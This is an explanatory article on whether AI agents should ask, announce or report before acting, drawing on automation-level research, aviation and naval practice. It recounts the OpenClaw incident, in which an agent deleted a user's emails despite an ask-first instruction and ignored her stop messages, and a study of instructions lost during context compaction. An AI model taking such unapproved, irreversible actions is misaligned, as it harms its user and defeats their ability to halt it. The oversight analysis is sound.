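# Announcing an action versus asking permission in the oversight of AI agents

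## What is the difference between asking, announcing and reporting?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands on a computer, sending messages or changing files. Most current agents are built around a language model, which by itself produces only text. To act, the model writes a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and gives the details of its use, such as "delete" and a list of message numbers. An ordinary program reads the call, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. An agent may repeat this hundreds of times on a long task.

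A person can intervene after an agent writes a tool call and before the call runs. The surrounding program can hold the call until somebody approves it, hold it for a set time, or run it at once and notify someone just before or just after. These designs differ most in what happens when the person responsible for the agent doesn't respond. The choice matters little while the agent is only reading files, but it matters a good deal when the agent is about to pay an invoice or erase a folder and that person is in a meeting, asleep, or no longer reading the messages.

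### Two hundred old emails

Suppose an agent has gone through someone's inbox, picked out 200 old emails and is ready to delete them.

Under an ask-first design, the agent lists the emails, asks whether to delete them, and stops. It usually asks through a permission prompt, an on-screen request to approve or refuse one action. If the owner is at lunch, the agent waits until they return, and if they never answer, it leaves the emails where they are.

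Under notice-then-act, the agent writes that it will delete the emails at three o'clock unless the owner objects. If the owner doesn't object, the agent deletes them, whether the owner read the message and agreed or never saw it.

An announcement without a veto looks similar on screen. The agent writes "Deleting 200 old emails now" and deletes them at the same moment. The owner knows what is happening, which can be useful, but any objection comes too late to stop the deletion.

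Under act-then-report, the agent deletes the emails and tells the owner afterwards. The owner can restore them if the mail service keeps a trash folder, or tell the agent not to do it again.

| Design | When the person learns of the action | Does the action wait? | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-first | Before | Yes, until the person answers | No |
| Notice-then-act | Before | Yes, for a set time | Yes |
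| Announcement without a veto | As it begins | No | Nothing; the action goes ahead whatever the person says |
| Act-then-report | After | No | The result stands |

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have older names for asking and announcing. They call it management by consent when automation waits for approval, and management by exception when it proceeds unless someone stops it.

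The email example is close to a real case. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an autonomous agent, OpenClaw, access to her main inbox after it had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). This was a clear instruction to ask first, but the agent went ahead anyway. A screenshot that the programmer Willison (2026) posted on his weblog shows the agent's chat messages, each with the command it was executing. One includes the comment "Nuclear option" and a plan to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Between the messages, Yue asks what is going on. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that she had told it to confirm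 before acting and ended up "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox".

TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry uses the more cautious wording that it "reportedly tried to delete" them. Either way, Yue told the agent to ask first, and it did something very close to announcing its actions without giving her a veto. Her instruction was addressed to the model, and nothing outside the model appears to have held the commands back. An agent is ask-first only if the tool call actually waits for approval, which an instruction to the model does not guarantee.

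### The commit point and the veto window

Every action has a commit point, after which the agent can no longer undo it. An outgoing email reaches that point when it is handed over for delivery. A deletion reaches it when the trash folder is emptied, if deleted mail goes to one, or when the server carries out the command, if the command erases the mail outright.

A task can also have many commit points. An agent that erases 200 emails with a single command passes one commit point, while an agent that erases them one at a time passes 200, so an owner who stops it after the thirtieth saves 170 emails. In a long series of small steps, an announcement without a veto for the first step also serves as a clumsy notice for all the later ones. This is why it made sense for Yue to rush to her computer.

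The veto window is the time between the announcement and the commit point. If an agent announces at two o'clock that it will erase the emails at three, the window is an hour. In an announcement without a veto, the window is zero or too short for anyone to use. In act-then-report, the message comes after the action, so there is no window, though there may be time to undo the action. Ask-first needs no veto window because the commit point cannot arrive until the person has answered.

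### Levels 5, 6 and 7, and the one in between

Engineers were sorting machines this way long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, sets out ten levels of automation. At level 1, the person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 10, the computer does the job if it decides the job needs doing, and it also decides whether to tell anyone.

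Levels 5 to 7 of the 1978 scale distinguish asking, announcing and reporting. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reprints the list. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves (ask-first). At level 6, it selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it" (notice-then-act). At level 7, it does the whole job and then tells the human what it did (act-then-report). From level 8 upward, the human may hear nothing without asking, or hear only what the computer decides to pass on.

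The wording of level 6 later changed. In the version that circulates most widely today, the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Even a two-second limit meets this definition, whereas the 1978 wording requires enough time, which rules out a countdown too short for anyone to use. The older wording is the better standard for judging an AI agent because it requires the machine's designer to show that the person could have stopped the action.

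A machine that announces an action and performs it at once falls between levels 6 and 7 of the ten-level list. Level 6 gives the operator time to veto the action, and at level 7 the machine informs the operator only after acting. Toshiyuki Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Neville Moray added level 6.5 for this case in 1998. The advance notice keeps the operator from being confused by what the machine does.

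Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), a short primer in Japanese, gives examples from transport:

- Level 6: when the cabin of an Airbus A350 suddenly loses pressure, the computer warns the pilots and counts down from ten. Unless they cancel the warning or take manual control, at zero the aircraft turns aside from its course, to keep clear of traffic below, and begins an emergency descent.
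- Level 6.5: a Japanese train-protection system, ATS-P, sounds an alarm and applies the emergency brake together when a train is likely to run past a stop signal.
- Level 7: some cars brake hard to avoid a collision and display a message about it only once they have stopped.

Inagaki, writing about aircraft and trains, puts the scale's main dividing line between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the computer acts only when a person has explicitly told it to, so silence counts as "no". From level 6 on, it can act without asking permission, so silence counts as "yes".

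### One car, five messages

A few words can move a system across that line. Inagaki (2017), in *Automated Driving*, a talk given in Tokyo, considered a car that drives itself under certain conditions and calls on the driver to take over when it reaches their limit. This car is at level 3 on the scale used by SAE, the engineers' society, which is different from the levels of automation. The action at issue is the automation switching itself off. The driver's job is to take the wheel in every version of the message, but the rest of the message varies, and so does what happens if the driver does not respond.

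| Level | Message to the driver | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "Intervene and resume control within 10 sec." | The system switches off after ten seconds; nobody is driving |
| 5 | Resume control; the system switches off after confirming that you have | The system stays on and brings the car to a minimal-risk state |
| 6 | Resume control within ten seconds, or veto if you disagree | The system switches off after ten seconds; nobody is driving |
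| 6.5 | Resume control at once; the system "is about to deactivate" | The system switches off immediately; nobody is driving |
| 7 | Resume control at once; the system "has just deactivated" | Nobody is driving already |

If the driver vetoes at level 6, the car brings itself to a minimal-risk state, such as a stop at the roadside. This lets a driver who is not ready say so, which the baseline message does not allow. Inagaki ranks the risk as lowest at level 5, followed by level 6, the baseline and level 6.5.

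A short calculation gives the order of the first three. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over, and assume that it is the same for the baseline, level 5 and level 6. Let *a* be the benefit when the driver takes over successfully, *b* the benefit when the car brings itself to safety, and *c* the cost when nobody is driving. At level 6, a driver who does not take over either vetoes, with probability *v*, or stays silent, with probability *n*, so that *v* + *n* = 1 − *p*. The expected values are:

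- Baseline: *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- Level 5: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*
- Level 6: *pa* + *vb* − *nc*

Level 6 beats the baseline by *v*(*b* + *c*), which is the value of the chance to veto. Level 5 beats level 6 by *n*(*b* + *c*), and in this case the whole disadvantage of notice-then-act comes from the unready drivers who say nothing. If they all used the veto, *n* would be zero and the two levels would be equally good.

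Wording has this power only when the software follows it. A level 5 message would be false if the automation switched off after ten seconds regardless of the answer. The wording also has to offer the veto, and Inagaki's examples changed on this point. *Human-Machine Collaborations for Sensible Automated Driving* (Inagaki, 2016) gave "Could you take over control in 10 sec?" as a level 5 message. Its level 6 message announced that the automation would be deactivated in ten seconds and mentioned no way to refuse. A year later, the level 6 message included an explicit invitation to veto, and a bare ten-second demand had become the baseline, which ranked worse. The later version is surely right, because a countdown that nobody can stop is only a delayed announcement.

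Silence should not always mean no. The second set of messages in the 2017 talk concerns the car's emergency manoeuvre. The levels mean the same as in the first set, but here it is dangerous for the car to do nothing. At level 5, the car brings itself to safety only if the driver pushes a button. At level 6, it does so within ten seconds unless the driver vetoes. A silent driver is therefore better off at level 6, since at level 5 the manoeuvre never starts.

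### Which actions reach a person at all

An agent that asked permission for every tool call would be too tedious to use. It would also encourage approval fatigue, in which people read requests less carefully as the requests pile up. Most systems therefore sort actions before anyone sees them.

One way to sort actions is by a standing rule, a decision made in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a whole class of them. A mailbox owner might let the agent read and label anything, make it ask before deleting more than ten messages, and forbid it to send mail to strangers. The vendor can write such rules too. Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation* describes a confirmation step that the company's to-do-list software adds by itself whenever a user builds an automation with a high-impact step, such as a bulk deletion. The automation pauses and shows the user a question such as "Delete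 12 completed tasks?", with the choices Delete and Cancel.

Tsamados and colleagues distinguish between two ways the need for a human decision can arise. Sometimes it is known beforehand, because a certain type of action always requires approval. At other times it arises from an irregular situation that nobody prepared the system for. Standing rules work well for the known types, but they don't cover situations their authors didn't anticipate. For example, a rule won't stop a routine-looking deletion that includes the only copy of a contract unless it was written with contracts in mind.

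An automated reviewer is a separate model meant to catch such cases. It checks each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The idea has a precedent in safety engineering. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* describes a "critic" that validates or approves a system's automated decisions and may be a technical control function or a human being. With the 200 emails, a reviewer might let the agent act on 188 old newsletters and refer 12 messages from the owner's lawyer to the owner. The owner then receives a question about the 12 messages and, at best, a report about the other 188.

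So the same agent can be ask-first for some deletions and act-then-report for others. Calling a whole product "ask-first" is imprecise unless one specifies which actions the label covers.

### The case against the scale

The ten levels have drawn heavy criticism, most of it deserved. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) calls the list "mind-limiting" because a single line from human control to computer automation implies that more automation always means less control. He would put the two on separate axes, so that a design can score high on both. A camera or a lift automates a great deal, yet its users still feel that they are operating it. A surgical robot can make a surgeon's control finer. An airbag combines high automation with low control, since there is no time for anyone to intervene. Even Sheridan remarked in 2000, as Shneiderman notes,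 that the level descriptions had been "taken more seriously than were expected".

Others object to the scale for different reasons. Matthew Johnson and colleagues see people and computers as co-active partners in a task, which is hard to reconcile with a list that assigns the machine a fixed share of the work. Shneiderman himself rejects the idea of such a partnership. Tsamados and colleagues report doubts about whether the taxonomy has enough empirical support and whether a person and a machine can replace each other as neatly as the levels imply. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human performance alongside automation, agree with a colleague that outcomes also depend on factors such models leave out, including teamwork and trust. Sheridan himself helped to split the scale in 2000 by applying it separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action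 out. This split is useful for describing an email agent that searches and sorts messages and chooses which to delete entirely by itself, but still needs approval to delete them.

The scale is still in use despite all this. A 2026 interview study, *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, used its ten levels to sort what workers wanted. Some wanted a robot that thinks for itself but never acts without consent, which is level 5. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, also from 2026, instead recommends describing medical robots on four dimensions, because a single autonomy label can hide differences in human oversight.

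The critics are right to object to treating the scale as a ladder, because nothing shows that level 6 is one unit more automated than level 5 or that moving up is progress. The distinction based on silence needs neither assumption. It concerns a single action, and anyone can test it by removing the person and seeing whether the action happens. Two agents with the same model and the same skill at spotting old mail can differ only in whether they wait for a reply before acting. On Shneiderman's axes they would be equally automated, but the one that waits would leave its owner with more control. The test also applies to partners, since even colleagues who trust each other completely need to know whether "I'll send it at five" requires a reply.

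The silence test does not distinguish between notice-then-act, an announcement without a veto and act-then-report, because the emails disappear under all three when the owner is absent. To tell them apart, one has to ask whether a present owner's objection could have reached the program before the commit point.

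## Why let a machine announce an action instead of asking?

The case for announcing comes from settings where waiting for permission can do real harm: aircraft, where the time for a decision can run out in a second or two, and organisations whose leaders would hold everyone up if they had to approve every action. Waiting does less harm when an agent asks before deleting old emails, because if nobody answers, the worst result is a full inbox.

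### An engine failure on the runway

Suppose an engine fails while an airliner is speeding up for takeoff. If the plane is still below a speed called V1, the pilot should stop on the runway. Otherwise, the pilot should take off on the remaining power and then make an emergency landing. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather.

The rule is simple, but Inagaki (2003) points out in *Adaptive Automation* that the pilot has only one or two seconds to apply it. In that time the pilot has to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping, and start to close the throttles. A computer that asked "Stop the takeoff?" and waited for an answer would use up those seconds. The aircraft also keeps accelerating while the question is on the screen, so stopping may no longer be the right choice by the time the pilot says "yes".

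Inagaki built a probability model to find out who should decide. In the model, the sensor sometimes gives a false alert. The pilot may also misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure, or may hesitate, unsure whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions both cause losses, which depend on the circumstances. Inagaki then compared the expected loss after an alert when the pilot is in charge and when the computer is.

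A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how the trade-off works. Take an aircraft just below V1. Let *q* be the probability that the alert is genuine and *F* the cost of a needless stop at high speed. Let *h* be the probability that the pilot cannot decide in time, and *D* the cost of a late decision about a real failure, such as braking with too little runway left. Assume, generously, that a pilot who decides in time is always right, and that one who hesitates over a false alert simply carries on, which is the right thing to do. The expected losses are:

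- The computer stops the aircraft at every alert: (1 − *q*)*F*
- The pilot decides: *qhD*

The computer does better than the pilot when *h* is greater than (1 − *q*)*F*/*qD*. If a late decision does ten times as much harm as a needless stop and half of all alerts are false, the computer does better once the pilot hesitates more than one time in ten. If nine alerts in ten are genuine, the threshold falls to about one in ninety. At low speed, with plenty of runway left, a late decision does little harm, and the pilot's ability to spot a false alert matters more than the computer's speed.

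Inagaki's own result is similar. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between those speeds, who should have authority depends on the situation.

Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that clearer messages alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between pilot and computer did. An "Engine failure" alert means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to translate it before acting. A display that showed "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step, and Inagaki had recommended such a display if the pilot was always to make the decision.

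This is a strong argument against always waiting for approval but a weaker one for notice-then-act, because one or two seconds is too short for a useful veto. Notice-then-act needs a little more time, as in a system Inagaki describes for combat aircraft. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the computer warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does so aggressively, the computer does not intervene. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the aircraft clear. The computer has good reason to act on silence here, since a pilot who hears that warning and does nothing has probably lost consciousness or lost track of the ground.

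Most jobs that people give to AI agents, such as tidying an inbox, have no deadline like this, though defending a network during an attack might.

### Telling a pilot who cannot object

Inagaki wanted the machine to announce its action even when there is no time for a veto, to avoid what aviation researchers call an automation surprise. In an automation surprise, the machine does something unexpected, and the operator cannot tell what it is doing, why, or what it will do next.

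*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an Airbus A330 that crashed during a test flight at Toulouse in 1994. Eight seconds after takeoff, the left engine was set to idle to simulate a failure. At the same time, the autopilot switched to a mode for levelling off at the altitude the crew had set, and the pilots did not notice. The autopilot had calculated its climb with both engines working, and it kept raising the nose to reach a rate that one engine could not provide. The pilots saw that something was wrong but could not work out what the autopilot was doing. By the time the captain disconnected it, the nose was 31.6 degrees up and it was too late to recover.

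Level 6.5 is meant to prevent this kind of confusion in an emergency. Inagaki (2004), in *Function Allocation between Humans and Machines*, applies it to a car whose sensors detect that the vehicle ahead is slowing sharply. If there is no time to prompt the driver, the car can brake and report it afterwards, or it can announce the braking as it begins. The driver has no say in either case, but the announcement makes the braking less likely to surprise them.

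If an email agent announces "Deleting 200 old emails now," an owner who sees messages disappearing at least knows that the agent, not an intruder, is deleting them, and knows what to switch off.

### A pilot with too much to do

A person can also run short of time because they have too much else to do. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, applied management by consent and management by exception to the work of pilots. Under management by consent, the automation needs the pilot's agreement before it starts a new phase of flight or a critical procedure. Under management by exception, it can go through all of them unless the pilot objects, so in principle it takes the pilot's attention only when something is wrong rather than at every such step.

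Billings thought pilots should remain in command under management by exception. As Inagaki summarises his principles, people bear the final responsibility for the safety of a flight and must therefore be in command. The automation must also be predictable, and pilot and automation must each have information about the other's intentions. Management by exception depends heavily on these last two requirements, because pilots can object only to actions they can anticipate.

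William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive aids for pilots, argued in 1988 that people need an aid most when their workload leaves them the least attention to spare for it. Anyone with enough attention to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the job with little or no help.

The crash of American Airlines Flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 fits this description. A ground-proximity alarm sounded, and the pilots immediately pulled up and applied full thrust. But they forgot to retract the speed brakes, wing panels they had extended earlier to descend faster. The aircraft hit a mountain less than twenty seconds later. Inagaki argues that the aircraft should have retracted the brakes automatically, since it is hard to imagine anyone wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. Asking for permission would have given an overloaded crew another task.

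But an announcement takes attention too. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, some aircraft delay the fire bell until they have climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after V1, because the crew has more urgent work. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki encountered the same problem in a simulated nuclear plant emergency, which Inagaki describes in the 2003 chapter. They modelled the tasks for shutting off the flow of coolant through a pipe, and compared automation that asked permission, allowed a veto, or acted and then reported. The expected time to finish the job was shortest when the automation allowed a veto, but acting and then reporting put the least mental load on the operator.

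The operators in this study were simulated, so the workload figures depend on the model used to simulate them. The result still makes sense, because notice-then-act removes the wait for an answer but the operator must still decide whether to object. A report after the event removes that decision too. If the only reason for having an agent announce its actions is to reduce the operator's workload, a report may be enough.

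### Officers and programmers who don't wait for a yes

People often announce actions to each other, and some organisations make it a rule. The US Navy, for example, practises command by negation. The officer in tactical command of a group of ships puts one subordinate in charge of air defence, another in charge of hunting submarines, and so on. These subordinates act without waiting for orders and keep the senior officer informed, and the senior officer steps in only to stop or change something. Both arguments from aviation apply here. A missile may arrive before a request for permission gets an answer, and no single officer can direct every part of a battle.

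A related naval practice is the UNODIR message, short for "unless otherwise directed". A ship's captain might signal that, unless otherwise directed, the ship will leave its station at six to refuel. If no reply comes, the ship leaves. This is a pure form of notice-then-act, and it has the same weakness, because a captain who sends the message at five to six gives the admiral little chance to object.

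David Marquet, who took command of the nuclear submarine USS *Santa Fe* in 1999, wanted his officers to announce their actions for a different reason. In his book *Turn the Ship Around!* he recalls ordering a speed setting that the submarine's backup motor did not have. An experienced officer knew this and passed the order on anyway, because the captain had given it. Marquet then stopped giving most orders. An officer who wanted to dive would say "I intend to submerge the ship" and explain that it was safe because the water was deep enough, the crew were all below and the ship was ready. Marquet would answer "Very well".

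That reply makes "I intend to" a weaker example of silence as consent than people often suppose, because the captain was there and normally answered. Officers had to make their own checks before stating an intention, whereas they could leave the checks to the captain if they only asked, "May I submerge?" An AI agent can copy the useful part of this by giving its reasons along with its plan, so that the reader can check them.

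The Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers write widely used open-source software, relies on silence more directly. Under its practice of lazy consensus, a contributor posts a proposal to the project's mailing list, says they will go ahead if nobody objects, and usually waits at least 72 hours. The wait gives volunteers in different time zones, most of whom have other jobs, time to read the message. Anyone who vetoes a change to the code must give a technical reason. Some projects also let contributors make routine changes first and have others review them afterwards (act-then-report).

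Marquet and Apache both made exceptions to this. Marquet kept the order to fire weapons for himself. An Apache project needs at least three votes in favour to publish a release, even if nobody on the mailing list objects.

### What silence is worth

In these organisations, silence is evidence that people agree, and the strength of that evidence depends on two probabilities. Let *d* be the probability that the reader would object to an action after thinking about it. Let *c* be the probability that such an objection would arrive in time, which requires the reader to see the notice, understand it and speak up. If readers who agree say nothing, the probability that a silent reader would have objected is *d*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *dc*).

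Suppose the reader would object to one action in ten. If 95% of objections arrive in time, silence cuts the chance of an unspoken objection from 10% to about 0.6%. If only 30% arrive in time, the chance falls only to about 7%, so the sender learns little from the silence.

The Navy and Apache keep *d* low and *c* high. Trained subordinates rarely propose something outrageous. Shared doctrine helps them know what their superiors would want and helps the superiors notice unusual messages. The sender knows who will read the notice, and on a warship somebody is on watch day and night. An officer may have to answer for sending a misleading notice or for ignoring a clear one.

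An AI agent with one busy user meets some of these conditions better than others. It may be good at sorting mail, but its record can be a poor guide to what it will do next, as Summer Yue found. The user can supply some doctrine by writing standing rules, but "clear out the old mail" leaves out much that a colleague of ten years would know, such as which old messages might matter in a lawsuit.

A bigger problem is that nobody may read the notice. A notice to an Apache mailing list reaches many people, any of whom can object, but a personal agent notifies only one person, who may be asleep. Inagaki's 2004 paper gives a driving example in which a car warns that it will switch off its lane-keeping aid in ten seconds unless the driver steers more actively. A driver who misses the warning may not realize the aid is off until the car fails to follow the next bend.

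Users also have less training than naval officers. In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Inagaki (2005) warns designers not to assume that ordinary drivers understand the automation in their cars as well as pilots are expected to understand theirs. He adds that automation surprises even trained pilots. Most people with an email agent are closer to drivers than to pilots, because they have had no instruction in what its notices mean or how quickly they must respond.

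An agent can't be held accountable by being relieved of command, as an officer can. The consequences of a bad deletion fall on the user, the company that supplied the agent, or both.

The naval analogy gives little support to a personal agent that announces a deletion at three in the morning, when its user is unlikely to be reading. It gives more support to a coding agent that posts a proposed change where a whole team will see it and waits three days, especially if the team can reverse the change later. It also fits better when a single user has told the agent that they will be watching its messages for the next hour.

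### Who does the work, and who takes the blame?

Many people object that announcing an action only seems to benefit the user. Under ask-first, a user who ignores the agent's requests may lose some time but won't lose any emails. Under notice-then-act, the user has to read every notice before its deadline to be equally safe. If something goes wrong, there is also a record that the agent told the user and the user didn't respond.

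Some evidence from aviation supports this objection. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reports that as automation took over direct control of aircraft, pilots made fewer wrong inputs but failed more often to step in when they should have. Management by exception invites the same mistake. The aviation researcher Amy Pritchett makes a similar complaint about newer autonomous systems in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*. She says that "human operators are poor monitors" and warns that designers expect people to spot subtle problems and take over instantly while remaining responsible for the outcome.

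Asking permission does not protect the user from blame either, because a click on "Allow" is stronger evidence against the user than silence. In 1998 Inagaki compared the principle of human command to giving operators sweets in normal times and whipping them in an emergency. He complained that it makes them take final responsibility for an accident even when bad design or poor maintenance helped cause it.

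Whether the user agreed to the arrangement matters more. Inagaki would let automation take life-saving action without being told to at the time, provided the operator had approved such actions beforehand. The same reasoning can apply to an inbox. An owner who has told the agent to announce newsletter deletions a day in advance has made a decision and can fairly be held responsible for it. If the vendor switched on a ten-minute countdown by default, the owner's silence doesn't show that they decided anything, and most of the blame belongs to whoever chose the countdown.

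The reply about work is less convincing, because announcing saves effort only if the user can safely ignore most of the notices. Checking every notice would take about as much work as approving every action. Pritchett faults most autonomous systems for being unable to recognise their own limits and call for help. An agent that could do this could announce routine deletions and ask about doubtful ones. But the user would then depend on the agent to tell them apart, and Yue's agent did not ask even when told to.

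## What must be true for an announcement to give a real veto?

An agent that writes "I'll delete 200 old emails at three unless you object" has given its owner a veto only if the owner could actually use it. Five things have to happen before the commit point:

1. The notice arrives on a device that the owner has at hand.
2. The owner notices it.
3. The owner understands what the agent will do, and when.
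4. The owner has time to decide whether the action is a mistake.
5. The owner's "stop" takes effect.

Each of these takes time, so the veto window has to be longer than their sum:

*window > delivery + noticing + reading + deciding + stopping*

Suppose delivery takes 2 seconds, noticing 180, reading 20, deciding 10 and stopping 5. (These figures, like the probabilities below, are illustrative.) The total is 217 seconds, so a 30-second countdown gives this owner no veto. Even an owner who was watching the screen when the notice came would have no veto, because the other four steps take 37 seconds.

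A short countdown can work when the person can notice and respond quickly. The Airbus A350 gives its pilots ten seconds to cancel an automatic emergency descent, but they are already in their seats and a sudden loss of cabin pressure is hard to miss. The owner of an inbox may be on a train with their phone in a bag, and could miss a countdown that short.

Noticing takes most of the 217 seconds and is the hardest step to predict. If the owner typically needs 217 seconds, a window of that length will be too short about half the time, so the designer has to plan for a slow response.

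### Why a five-minute window can stop so little

Time alone is not enough, because the owner may read the notice and see nothing wrong with it. The chance that the owner stops a bad action is a product of three probabilities:

*P(effective veto) = P(noticed in time) × P(judged wrong, given noticed) × P(stop lands in time)*

Here "noticed in time" means early enough to leave time for the remaining steps. The last probability is conditional on the owner having tried to stop the action.

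Suppose the window is five minutes. The owner notices in time with probability 0.6, recognises a bad action with probability 0.5, and succeeds in stopping it with probability 0.95. The product is 0.285, so the owner stops about 29% of bad actions, even though the window is well over 217 seconds.

A longer window would mainly help the owner see the notice in time. But an owner who saw every notice in time would still stop only 47.5% of bad actions, because they would overlook half of the mistakes they read about. At that point, a better notice would help more than a longer wait. For example, the owner can judge almost nothing from "Delete 200 old emails", but the mistake is obvious in "Delete 188 newsletters and 12 emails from your lawyer".

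If the agent announces the deletion and starts without waiting, at five emails a second, it erases all 200 in 40 seconds. The owner who needs 217 seconds to stop it is almost three minutes too late. The owner who was watching the screen, and needs 37 seconds, saves the last 15 emails. If the agent erased one email every five seconds instead, even the slower owner would save more than 150. Limiting an agent's speed can therefore partly replace a veto window, at least when the action consists of many small steps.

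### Three minutes in Summer Yue's inbox

The OpenClaw incident of February 2026 is a good test of these conditions because Summer Yue was watching and knew the agent was making a mistake.

Yue ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini and sent it instructions by chat. According to *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* (Tom's Hardware), the agent was already archiving old email from some accounts when she asked it to check her main inbox too and wait for her approval before acting.

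That inbox was far larger than her test inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every email an agent reads uses some of it. When the window is nearly full, the agent's software has a model summarise the session so far, and the agent continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue explained that her inbox was "too huge" and had triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction.

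The agent then started clearing the inbox, posting its commands in the chat as it ran them. One included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". According to Willison's description of the screenshot, Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on until she reached the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she later told the agent she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".

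| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| The notice arrives | Yes, in the chat |
| The owner notices | Yes, by 6:00 at the latest |
| The owner understands | Partly; the notices were raw commands, though some had plain comments |
| There is time to decide | Not before any single command; by 6:01 Yue had decided to stop the rest |
| The stop takes effect before the commit point | Not by chat; killing the processes protected only the emails that were left |

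By 6:01, Yue had noticed the problem and judged the deletion wrong, so for the emails still in her inbox, the first two probabilities in the formula were both 1. The chance that a chat message would stop the agent was apparently zero. A countdown before each command would not have saved those emails if her objections had still failed to stop the agent.

### Why "STOP OPENCLAW" didn't stop OpenClaw

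OpenClaw did have an emergency stop that worked through the chat. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told Yue afterwards that the program itself catches a plain "stop". OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that, apart from the command "/stop", the program had accepted only six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt), and only when the message contained nothing else. "Stop" would have ended the run, but none of Yue's three messages, including "STOP OPENCLAW", was on the list.

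That is probably why her messages failed, although nobody has published logs that would confirm this. OpenClaw's developers seem to have concluded the same. Within days, the release notes for OpenClaw (2026) version 2026.2.24-beta.1 listed "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new stop phrases, which could now be followed by exclamation marks. All three of Yue's messages now appear in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. The current list leaves out "wait", which someone in a hurry might well type.

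A message that matches none of the phrases goes to the model as ordinary conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, if the agent is busy, the default setting currently lets running commands finish, then shows the model the message before its next decision. If a single command loops through a whole mailbox, a "please don't" may have to wait until the loop ends. The model also has to read the message correctly and obey it.

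*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agent research, warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Weeks of success on a test inbox don't prove that a person can stop the agent either, because an agent that behaves well never needs stopping. A better test is to fill a dummy inbox, tell the agent to empty it, send "stop" from a phone halfway through and count how many more emails it removes.

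### How an instruction gets lost

Yue's explanation for the lost instruction is plausible but may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. She said she might have missed something and hadn't worked that part out yet.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compaction could cause this kind of failure. The researchers built an email agent on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and gave it tools to list, read and delete messages. They asked it to suggest deletions and told it, "don't act until I tell you to". Once the session passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the software compacted it. The researchers then sent a short message such as "continue",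 which did not give permission to delete anything.

The experiment covered 100 sessions, combining 20 random seeds with five wordings of that message. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions.

The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent working from such a summary has no reason to ask for permission.

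Wang and colleagues also tested other kinds of instruction and other ways of compacting a session. On average, only 17% of the inserted instructions survived. Session length made a large difference. In one set of agent sessions, about 90% survived in sessions of 10,000 tokens, and the share fell as sessions grew. This fits Yue's experience with her two inboxes, although the small one may never have triggered compaction.

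This evidence makes Yue's account credible, though it doesn't prove what happened on her Mac mini, where the model may have been a different one. It also suggests that testing an agent on a small inbox is a poor way to predict how it will behave on a large real one.

### An instruction is not a gate

Repeating the instruction can reduce violations without eliminating them. When Wang and colleagues repeated it in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13 out of 100.

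They also built a tool that stores such instructions separately and adds them back after each compaction. With this tool, more than 90% of instructions survived, and models chose the permitted action in 93.4% to 96.3% of tests. They still chose wrongly in roughly one test out of every 15 to 27. That error rate would be excellent for a request to write in short sentences, but it is too high for a rule against deleting things without permission.

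Yue's agent offered a similar remedy. It apologised and said it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory: show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute. Tom's Hardware points out that text in the agent's memory file survives compaction, unlike an order in the chat. But the rule is still only text, so it works only if the model follows it.

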